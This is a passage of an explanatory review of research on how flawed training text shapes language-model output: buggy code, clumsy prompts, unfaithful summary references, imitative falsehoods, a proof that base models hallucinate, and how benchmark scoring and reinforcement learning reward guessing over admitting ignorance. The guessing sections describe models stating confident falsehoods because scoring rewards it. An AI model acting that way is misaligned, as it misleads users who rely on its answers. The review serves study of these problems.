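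They also considered whether the buggy examples merely confused Codex. A model may do badly on any input unlike its training text, which would be a failure of robustness rather than imitation. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, which should be familiar to the model. The growing gap supports them to some extent, since a larger model should be harder to confuse but better at recognising what sort of programmer wrote the code it is continuing. However, a larger model may also draw more on the examples in its prompt for any purpose, so the gap does not settle the matter.

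A later experiment produced a much bigger drop but is weaker evidence of imitation. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put the bug inside the function that the model had to finish. For one dataset, buggy-HumanEval, they took correct solutions, reversed one operator (for example, from plus to minus), and cut the code off somewhere after it. A second dataset, buggy-FixEval, used real mistakes from programming contests. The table shows the share of programs that passed all tests when completed by CodeGen, a 2-billion-parameter model.

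| What the model received with the task | Reversed operators | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first part | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| First part with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
| No first part | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| First part with a bug, after another model rewrote the suspect line | 24.9% | 7.2% |

The model did worse when given a buggy start to a program than when given no start at all. But when Dinh and colleagues read the failed programs, in 90% of cases the model had not reacted to the bug and had continued as it would have after correct code. They conclude that the model was too insensitive to the change, which is nearly the opposite of imitating a careless programmer.

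The design makes such failures almost certain, because the test includes only bugs that made the program's original ending fail. In one task, the program should report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the flawed code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The natural next line checks whether the balance is below zero, which now gives the wrong answer. To get the right answer without changing the earlier line, the model would have to check whether the balance is *above* zero, which hardly any programmer would write. The Codex test is older and smaller, but it is the better test of imitation because its buggy functions were finished and separate from the new one, so nothing stopped the model from solving the new problem correctly.

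### Clumsy requests to chatbots

Codex continued documents, but most people now use models that developers have fine-tuned to answer requests. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studies whether these models also write worse for people who write badly, with people who use English as a second language in mind. It introduces FABLE, a dataset of 190,911 versions of English prompts for writing tasks such as drafting an email, editing a text or writing fiction.

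The experiment started with about 174,000 real prompts in English and Chinese. The model Qwen3-32B translated the Chinese prompts into English of varying quality. Its instructions set a level from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent) for each of five dimensions from a scheme for marking English learners' essays. One request at level 1 begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". At level 4, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates".

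Zhou and colleagues gave the same 5,000 prompts to 34 open models. A rule-based checker counted errors in the replies, a second model scored their fluency on the same five dimensions, and a third scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how each dimension of the prompt related to the reply, holding the other dimensions constant.

| Dimension of the prompt | What it covers | Fluency of the reply when the prompt is better | Quality of the reply when the prompt is better |
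|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Relevant, developed ideas | Higher | Higher, a larger effect |
| Organisation | Logical order, coherence | Higher | Not estimated |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words | Higher | Higher, a smaller effect |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence structure | Lower | Higher, a smaller effect |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capitals | Lower | Higher, a larger effect |

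Misspellings and grammatical errors in the prompts did not noticeably carry over into the replies. But prompts with thin content, weak organisation or poor vocabulary tended to get replies with lower fluency and quality scores. Each extra point on a dimension of the prompt went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in the quality of the reply. A model ten times as large scored about 0.21 points higher, so one point on the most influential dimension went with about the same gain as using a model 4.6 times the size.

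Badly spelled prompts got worse answers, but the answers were not badly spelled. If the models were imitating the user's writing, the errors should have appeared in the replies. A simpler explanation is that errors make a request harder to understand. Zhou and colleagues suggest something similar, that content and mechanics may matter most because they determine how clear the request is. Since they tested no base models on these prompts, their results cannot show whether fine-tuning prevented the copying.

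The evidence that models mirror weak organisation and vocabulary is less secure than the spelling result. It comes from three models outside the 34 (Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B), and the analysis did not control for the length or subject of the prompt. A detailed request for an essay on economic policy will get a richer reply than a request for a birthday greeting, regardless of who writes the request or how well. The five scores also overlap. The other variables accounted for more than 80% of the variation in organisation, so Zhou and colleagues left it out when they estimated the effects on quality, but they kept it in the analysis of mirroring. This overlap makes the separate estimates unreliable, which may be why better spelling appears to lower the fluency of replies.

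Models also did most of the judging. The fluency scores correlated moderately (0.47) with the known proficiency of the writers of 656 learner essays, as did the quality scores (0.55) with the average of two human raters on 100 replies. Both judges were also among the 34 models tested. The quality judge received a good translation of the original Chinese instead of the flawed prompt. This kept the prompt's bad English from directly influencing the score, but a reply could lose points for missing something that the flawed prompt had garbled or left out. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so some of it was lost.

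A model wrote the errors when asked to imitate poor English, and real learners may make different ones. The translated prompts were all originally in Chinese, and speakers of other languages have their own typical mistakes.

In a further analysis, again using only the three extra models, Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of real Chinese prompts with similar meanings, translated at different levels of skill, which removes much of the difference in subject. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better replies, while organisation made almost no difference and better grammar was associated with slightly worse replies.

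## How do flawed reference summaries affect the summaries a model writes?

A summary can state things that its source does not support. These errors are easier to trace to the training text than most factual errors, because each training example pairs a source with a reference summary, and a reader can compare the two. Before chatbots could summarise on request, developers trained summarisation models on hundreds of thousands of such pairs, and many of the reference summaries contained facts missing from their sources.

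### References that say more than their sources

Researchers collected news pages automatically and treated one part of each page as a summary of the rest, so few of these references were written to train a model. In CNN/DailyMail, which has about 287,000 training articles, the references are the bullet-point highlights published with each story. In XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, the reference is the sentence that introduces the article. The journalist wrote that sentence to be read first, so it often gives a person's full name and job, while the rest of the article may just say "Ms Wood".

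*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) includes such a case. The article, from a British election campaign, reports Ms Wood's criticism of the Conservatives. The reference summary begins "Plaid Cymru leader Leanne Wood" and says she accused rival parties of "dangerous and divisive rhetoric". The article, as printed in the paper, doesn't include her first name, her position or the quoted words. From the article alone, a model can predict this reference only by inventing all three.

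Log loss rewards a model for guessing a first name it doesn't know. Suppose that 80% of reference summaries give a first name for people like Wood and 20% use "Ms". A model that doesn't know Wood's first name minimises its loss by giving first names a combined probability of 80%, divided among the names that such people tend to have. If "Sarah" is the most likely option at 25%, greedy decoding writes "Sarah Wood". A model that learned some Welsh politics in pretraining could write "Leanne Wood" instead. The same example therefore trains a model to use its knowledge if it knows her first name, and to make things up if it doesn't.

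### What the systems learned from XSum

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues measured how often summaries contain material that the article does not support. They took 500 XSum articles and five one-sentence summaries of each: the reference and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported passage, whether it distorted something in the article or added something new. A summary counted as flawed only if all three marked at least one of the same words.

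| Source of the summary | Distorts the article | Adds unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalists (the references) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer started from the pretrained model BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |

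The systems added unsupported content almost as often as the journalists did, but distorted the article more than twice as often as the journalists. Flawed references are therefore unlikely to explain most of the distortions.

An addition is not necessarily false. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and checked only the systems' additions, using Wikipedia and Google. The systems had learned to add background as journalists do, but lacked the knowledge to do it accurately. For the BERT-based system, which did best, all three annotators accepted the flawed summary as true in only 7.8% of the 500 cases. That was about one in nine of its flawed summaries. For the other systems, the figure was between 2.6% and 5.4% of cases.

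ROUGE, the usual automatic score, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with the reference, and its correlation with the annotators' verdicts on faithfulness was only 0.16 to 0.20. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor and scored 45.7 out of 100 for shared words, while another got the man and the event right but wrongly called him a former candidate and scored 50.0. The verdicts correlated more strongly (0.43) with a separate model's estimates of whether the article implies the summary. Durmus and colleagues found no such relationship on XSum with an older model of that kind, so the choice of model matters.

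Durmus and colleagues also compared systems of the same design after training on different datasets. On average, 95% of raters called a sentence from their BERT-based system faithful when it had trained on CNN/DailyMail, but only 61% did when it had trained on XSum. For a system that can copy words, the figures were 70% and 40%. The references explain only part of the difference, because summarizing in the style of XSum also requires much more rephrasing, which gives a model more chances to make errors.

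### Tracing invented details to training examples

Planting errors on purpose gives stronger evidence. In *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) took XSum examples with "England" in both the article and the reference, and changed it to "China" in about half of those references. They planted three other swaps in the same way. Each swap affected between 0.35% and 1.2% of the training examples. After training on this data, BART-base, a small pretrained model, made the same swaps in summaries of new articles. Because "China" replaced "England" in about half of the references where it could, a good predictor would give the wrong country a probability of about one half, even though the swap was rare in the training data as a whole.

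The team then looked for the source of real errors. They trained a larger BART model on New York Times articles and their summaries, and 18% of the summaries it wrote named a person whom the article did not mention. They corrected 20 of these by hand, then briefly trained one copy of the model on the corrected versions and another on the faulty ones. They searched for training examples that the first copy predicted worse than the second, trained a classifier on the clearest cases, and used it to rank the rest. They then removed the suspect examples and retrained the model.

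| Training examples removed | Summaries with an invented name | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.05% | 44.54 |
| 20,000 found by the new method | 11.90% | 43.82 |
| 50,000 found by the new method | 5.24% | 42.51 |
| 50,000 found by an older tracing method | 17.86% | 41.16 |
| 23,000 whose references contain unsupported names | 7.14% | 44.94 |

Removing 50,000 examples chosen by the older method barely changed the error rate, so the improvement comes from removing the right examples rather than from training on fewer. The direct check for unsupported names, in the last row, came close to the best error rate without lowering ROUGE-L. But it works only for errors that a program can recognise, and the same program also measured the outcome.

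### Dropping bad references or rewriting them

Filtering out flawed references removes little data if most references are good. Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, cite an earlier filter for unsupported names that kept 99% of CNN/DailyMail but only 66% of XSum. They wanted a model to summarise a hospital stay from the notes that staff wrote during it, and used a section of the doctors' discharge summary as the reference. By their automatic check, the notes did not fully support 59% of the reference sentences. Dropping every reference with such a sentence would leave little training data.

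To repair the unsupported sentences, they first had a model corrupt supported ones by swapping medical terms and deleting phrases. A second model learned to restore each original from the corrupted version and the relevant notes. It then wrote ten candidate revisions for each of the 595,000 unsupported sentences, and a scoring rule picked the best. The table compares summarisers trained on different versions of the references. Coverage is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that appear in the output.

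| Treatment of the references | Medical terms without support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.2% |
| Drop those with much unsupported content | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Drop those without an admission note among the sources | 20.1% | 41.2% |
| Skip examples with a high loss during training | 36.3% | 47.4% |
| Replace unsupported sentences with the closest sentence in the notes | 5.4% | 52.4% |
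| Rewrite unsupported sentences | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Rewrite them with less copying from the notes | 5.6% | 57.1% |

Dropping flawed references halved the unsupported terms but lowered coverage by one to seven percentage points. Rewriting them reduced the errors much further and also raised coverage. Skipping high-loss examples, as Kang and Hashimoto proposed, hardly helped. With that method, the summariser first trains on every example, and Adams and colleagues suspect that it does not unlearn the patterns it picks up then.

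These figures probably overstate the benefit of rewriting, because the rule that chose among the candidates resembles the measures that scored the final summaries. A clinician also rated summaries of ten hospital stays from 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes rose from 1.5 with the original references to 3.2 with filtering and 3.5 with the rewriting that copies less. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 3.3 with filtering and 2.7 with that rewriting. The rewriting model handles one sentence at a time, so it can't preserve the order of a story.

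Larger models need far fewer fine-tuning examples, so people can clean the references by hand. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two medical students found 286 unsupported or wrong details in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. Many were correct but unsupported, because the doctors knew things that the hospital-course notes left out. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters produced 2.60 such details per summary after fine-tuning on these 100 summaries, and 1.55 after fine-tuning on cleaned versions, without missing more key facts.

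GPT-4 averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with five original examples in its prompt, 0.40 with five cleaned ones and 0.45 with none. The test covered only 20 patients, so these small differences could be due to chance. Even without fine-tuning on doctors' summaries, GPT-4 did much better than Llama 2, and it missed the fewest key facts when its prompt had no examples.

Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, found that the more recent models Mistral and Zephyr were still highly prone to inventing details after fine-tuning on a large set of hospital records. The remedy was to have the model list the medical terms it would use before writing each sentence, choosing them from a list drawn from the notes, while the reference summaries stayed unchanged.

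### How faithful are current models?

Most people now ask for summaries from a general chatbot that has not been fine-tuned on a summarisation dataset. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five such models from early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources included Chinese fiction, science papers, sets of news stories, recorded talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Raters who did not know who or what had written each summary ranked the human reference above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. On five-point scales, the references scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 higher for coherence.

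Several earlier studies had instead found that readers prefer the models' summaries. Liu and colleagues blame asking for a single overall preference, which can lead raters to overlook thin content when the prose is fluent. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters also gave an overall ranking and still preferred the human summaries. Differences in the references may matter too, since a BBC article's opening sentence is easy to beat as a summary of the rest of the article.

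A study's results also depend on how it checks facts. If it compares a summary only with its source, "Leanne" counts as an error even though it is true. When Liu and colleagues also checked each claim against outside sources, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on average. On the science papers, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the source was the only evidence, but their scores recovered when outside evidence was included.

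The models' remaining errors were most common in claims that require reasoning or combining information, not in simple background details. They therefore resemble the XSum experiment's distortions, which the references did not explain, more than its invented additions. Nobody has traced these errors to particular training examples. XSum and CNN/DailyMail are probably in many models' pretraining text, but they would be only a tiny part of it.

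### Conclusions that are too broad

A summary can also mislead by leaving out the limits of a finding. One trial found that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give this example in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, where they compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the quantity or group from a claim, moved a result from the past to the present tense, or turned a finding into advice. The table gives the share of texts with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts.

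| Writer | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but this is weak reassurance because the sample had only 100 abstracts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40%. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts.

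These figures are hard to interpret because, under the tense rule, changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broadening, though many readers would hardly notice the change. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

There is less evidence of slant, meaning results presented too favourably. *Faithful by Design* (2026) examined three models' summaries of clinical trials and concluded that they tended to present results favourably. Yet the average score for selective reporting was 2.71, on a scale where 3 means fully faithful. Unsupported claims were a much bigger problem, at 1.55. A single annotator scored the 51 examples.

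Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for the overgeneralisation, but tested neither directly. Models may have learned it from scientists, who often generalise too far. Of the 200 abstracts in the full set, 54% already contained a broad conclusion. Or fine-tuning may have caused it, if raters prefer confident answers that apply widely. They see some support for the second explanation in ChatGPT-4.5, which was still a research preview and overgeneralised less than the other new models apart from Claude. But this is one model, and they did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests a third, that models interpret general statements such as "the drug helps patients" more broadly than their authors intend. That could not explain the most frequent change Peters and Chin-Yee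 observed, in which the model left out a limit stated in the original text.

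## Do factual errors come from false statements in the training text?

People who ask a chatbot a question usually supply no source text, so a correct answer depends on what the model learned in training. Some wrong answers repeat false claims that people write, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Others, such as an invented birthday for a little-known professor, may not appear in any training document. A model can produce these even if every sentence in its training text is true.

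### Copied misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) define an **imitative falsehood** as a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. Next-token prediction rewards such answers, so a better predictor should give more of them. To test this, they wrote 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would get wrong because of a misconception. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false. Because even "No comment" met that standard, they also scored whether each answer was informative.

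| Who answered | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | – | 87% |

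The larger models were less truthful than the smallest one, but slightly more of their answers were both true and informative. Much of the smallest model's truthfulness score came from empty answers. For the question of what happens if you smash a mirror, its answer was "You smash a mirror", while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. The prompt encouraging truthfulness mostly replaced false answers with empty ones.

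The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues produced 437 of them by testing candidate questions on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, GPT-3's average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the second largest, then rose to 0.28 for the largest. GPT-Neo/J, a separate series of models not used to select questions, also became less truthful, from 43.6% true answers at its smallest size to 26.8% at its largest.

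The questions' odd wording does not explain the result, because larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, and paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. But the researchers did not trace the false answers to particular training documents, so their evidence of copying is indirect. The planted "China" errors in news summaries are more direct evidence that false training text causes false output, although that experiment involved fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

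Later models reversed the trend. Anthropic trained one to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. At the largest sizes, its score rose with size, but without this training it fell, as GPT-3's had. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human preferences, also improved at the largest sizes. A likely explanation is that large base models have learned both the myth and its correction, and fine-tuning makes them more likely to give the correction. The gains from size alone were tiny. Lin and colleagues estimated by simple extrapolation that an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48% on a multiple-choice version of the test, compared with 95% for people. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a high score from a current model could partly reflect memorised answers.

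### Errors from flawless text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a base model will produce some plausible falsehoods, which they call **hallucinations**, even when all its training text is true. As an example of hallucination, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

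The proof compares generating valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. Now build a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

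err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts that the model misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid").
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares two totals for the accepted texts: the probability the model gives them and their probability in the training distribution. It is the difference between the two.

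The model can fail the test in two ways. If it accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a valid text, it gives that text too little probability. The model assigns all the rejected valid texts a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the probability they should have must go either to accepted texts, which makes δ large, or to rejected errors, which the model will then sometimes generate.

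For example, a model with no information about one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model classifies them all as errors. It therefore misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Because it classifies no date as valid, δ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the true rate of 364/365 to one decimal place.

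The argument depends on δ being small, which training with log loss tends to ensure. If a model gives the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, slightly lowering or raising all their probabilities reduces the loss, so training should remove most of the difference.

The formula also explains why some errors are rare. Misspellings are easy to distinguish from correct spellings, so their err_iiv is low. This fits the small number of invented misspellings in GPT-2's text. Other errors occur because the model is unsuited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1 first spells the word out in its reasoning and correctly counts one.

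### Facts the corpus states only once

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on a base model's error rate, which is roughly the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the corpus. If 20% of the statements about birthdays are the only mention of a person's birthday, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The errors don't have to be about people whose birthdays appear only once in the training text, since the model may have memorised those birthdays. The bound builds on an estimator by Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a fifth of birthday statements appear only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source would concern someone whose birthday the corpus never gives. The model can only guess those birthdays,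 and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

With N training examples, the full bound for birthdays is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. With s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 7.7% for a million examples, 18.0% for 100 million and 19.3% for 10 billion. With only 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method does almost this well: for 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

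The theorem does not imply that every model makes errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that only recites random documents from an error-free corpus. The theorem allows both because their δ is large, which weakens the bound. The first puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in the corpus, and the second gives no probability to true text outside its training documents. Both would predict new text very badly. A model could also answer "I don't know" only about people whose birthdays were missing from its training data. In the example above, δ would then be about 0.2, and the bound would fall to roughly zero.

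Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some hallucination. The two positions are partly compatible, because the database system avoids errors by refusing almost every question, and a model that had to answer everything would make some mistakes.

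The bound also assumes that the training text is entirely true, that the questions come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that there is only one way to write each fact. Real training does not meet these assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where they fail. The bound further assumes that facts are random, but many real facts can be inferred, which reduces errors. For example, a surname is evidence of nationality, so a model can often correctly guess the nationality of a person it has never encountered.

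### Why fine-tuning doesn't stop the guessing

Fine-tuning does not have to preserve δ, so it could train a model to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers usually use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for that answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its criteria "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

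Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected points at 30% confidence | Expected points at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
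| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". The same incentive can arise in reinforcement learning when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model tries a question eight times, says "I don't know" seven times and makes one lucky guess. The average reward is 0.125. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the guess a value of +0.875 and each "I don't know" a value of −0.125, so training makes guessing more likely. Web search does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores higher on average when the search finds nothing.

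Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers in their instructions. Whatever the penalty, a model would then score best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. They prefer this to creating more specialised hallucination tests, because developers can ignore those and focus on better-known benchmarks.

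Binary grading clearly rewards guessing, but it is unclear how much of models' guessing it causes. Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with the survey of benchmarks, not by training models under different scoring rules. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also attributes guessing to binary grading, but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models learn this preference. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only one cause.

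The theory also simplifies what counts as an error. It treats a biography with one wrong date as equally wrong as one with ten invented facts, and it has no category for a hedged answer such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

### How often current models guess

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced one called *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their employer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now uses a harder version. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals.

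The figures for three of the models come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the firm's leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" and those in the last column are calculated from the published numbers. The last column shows how the same answers would score under a penalty of 9.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
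|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 29 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, gets more questions right than any other model except Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

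The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than Carbon, but it answers about 19 more questions in every 100 and gets roughly 12 of those extra answers wrong. It ranks below Carbon when the penalty is one point, though it would rank above Carbon if there were no penalty. With a penalty of 9 points, Argon would move from last place to first, although models told of such a penalty might refuse to answer more often.

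A model with a high hallucination rate can still make few errors. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly and has fewer left to get wrong. A model that knows little can also get a low rate by refusing to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

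Rates from different tests are not comparable either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first listed GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later. Both figures are far below the 50% on AA-Omniscience, which uses difficult questions and leaves correct answers out of the calculation.

The spread from 4% to about 57% suggests that pretraining does not make frequent guessing unavoidable. This matches the prediction of Kalai and colleagues' theory. The spread is weaker evidence that benchmark scoring causes the guessing, because the companies do not publish enough about their training to show why the Gemini models refuse more often. Scoring has begun to change, though. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main index, and *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's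 gain on that index partly to fewer hallucinations, although Argon only tied with GPT-6 Astra.

Models also make fewer errors because they have learned more facts. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models had net scores just above 0, so they answered at most about half the questions correctly. A year later, Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly on the harder version, though it still guesses on more than half of the questions it cannot answer.

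## Where does social bias come from, and does fine-tuning remove it?

A model's tendency to describe one nationality as lazy could come from the pretraining text, fine-tuning or both, and developers who want to reduce it need to know which.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the large collections of internet text used to train language models over-represent the viewpoints of socially dominant groups and contain biases that could harm marginalised people. The paper recommends paying for curation and documentation from the outset and collecting no more text than a team can document. Without documentation, outsiders can't measure the skew. Tech Policy Press' *Who Authors the Internet* points out that nobody can say precisely what share of ChatGPT's training text women wrote, or how much misogynist text got past the developers' filters.

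In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, training text includes corporate diversity statements, but also men's-rights forums and tabloid gossip. A model trained on all of it can learn that a sentence beginning "women are" is likely to continue with a sexist stereotype.

### From word counts to stereotypes

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how strongly a corpus associates two words, u and v:

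PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

P(u) and P(v) are the probabilities of each word, and P(u, v) is the probability of finding them together. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, estimate PMI from counts:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ (c₄₀(u, v) + 1) · M / ((c(u) + 1) · (c(v) + 1)) ]

Here M is the number of words in the corpus, c(u) and c(v) are the numbers of times u and v occur in it, and c₄₀(u, v) is the number of occurrences of u with v within 40 words on either side. Adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

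Suppose that a corpus of 1 billion words contains "Italy" 100,000 times, with these invented counts for two other words:

| Word | Occurrences | Occurrences of "Italy" with the word nearby | PMI with "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 20,000 | 480 | 7.9 |
| diligent | 5,000 | 60 | 6.9 |

"Lazy" appears near "Italy" eight times as often as "diligent" does, but it is also four times as common in general. The difference in PMI is about 1, which means that the association with "lazy" is twice as strong once word frequency is taken out. (Both values are high because unrelated words often fall within 40 words of each other by chance. This affects both equally, so it cancels out in the difference.)

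A model trained on this corpus lowers its log loss by giving "lazy" a higher probability when "Italy" has just appeared. Articles that debunk the stereotype also put the two words close together, so they raise the co-occurrence count just as articles that endorse it do, although a capable model can learn to tell the two kinds apart.

### When the preference appears

Yahia and colleagues followed this process through more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They mainly studied OLMo 2 (the predecessor of Olmo 3) at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Pythia, an older family of openly documented base models.

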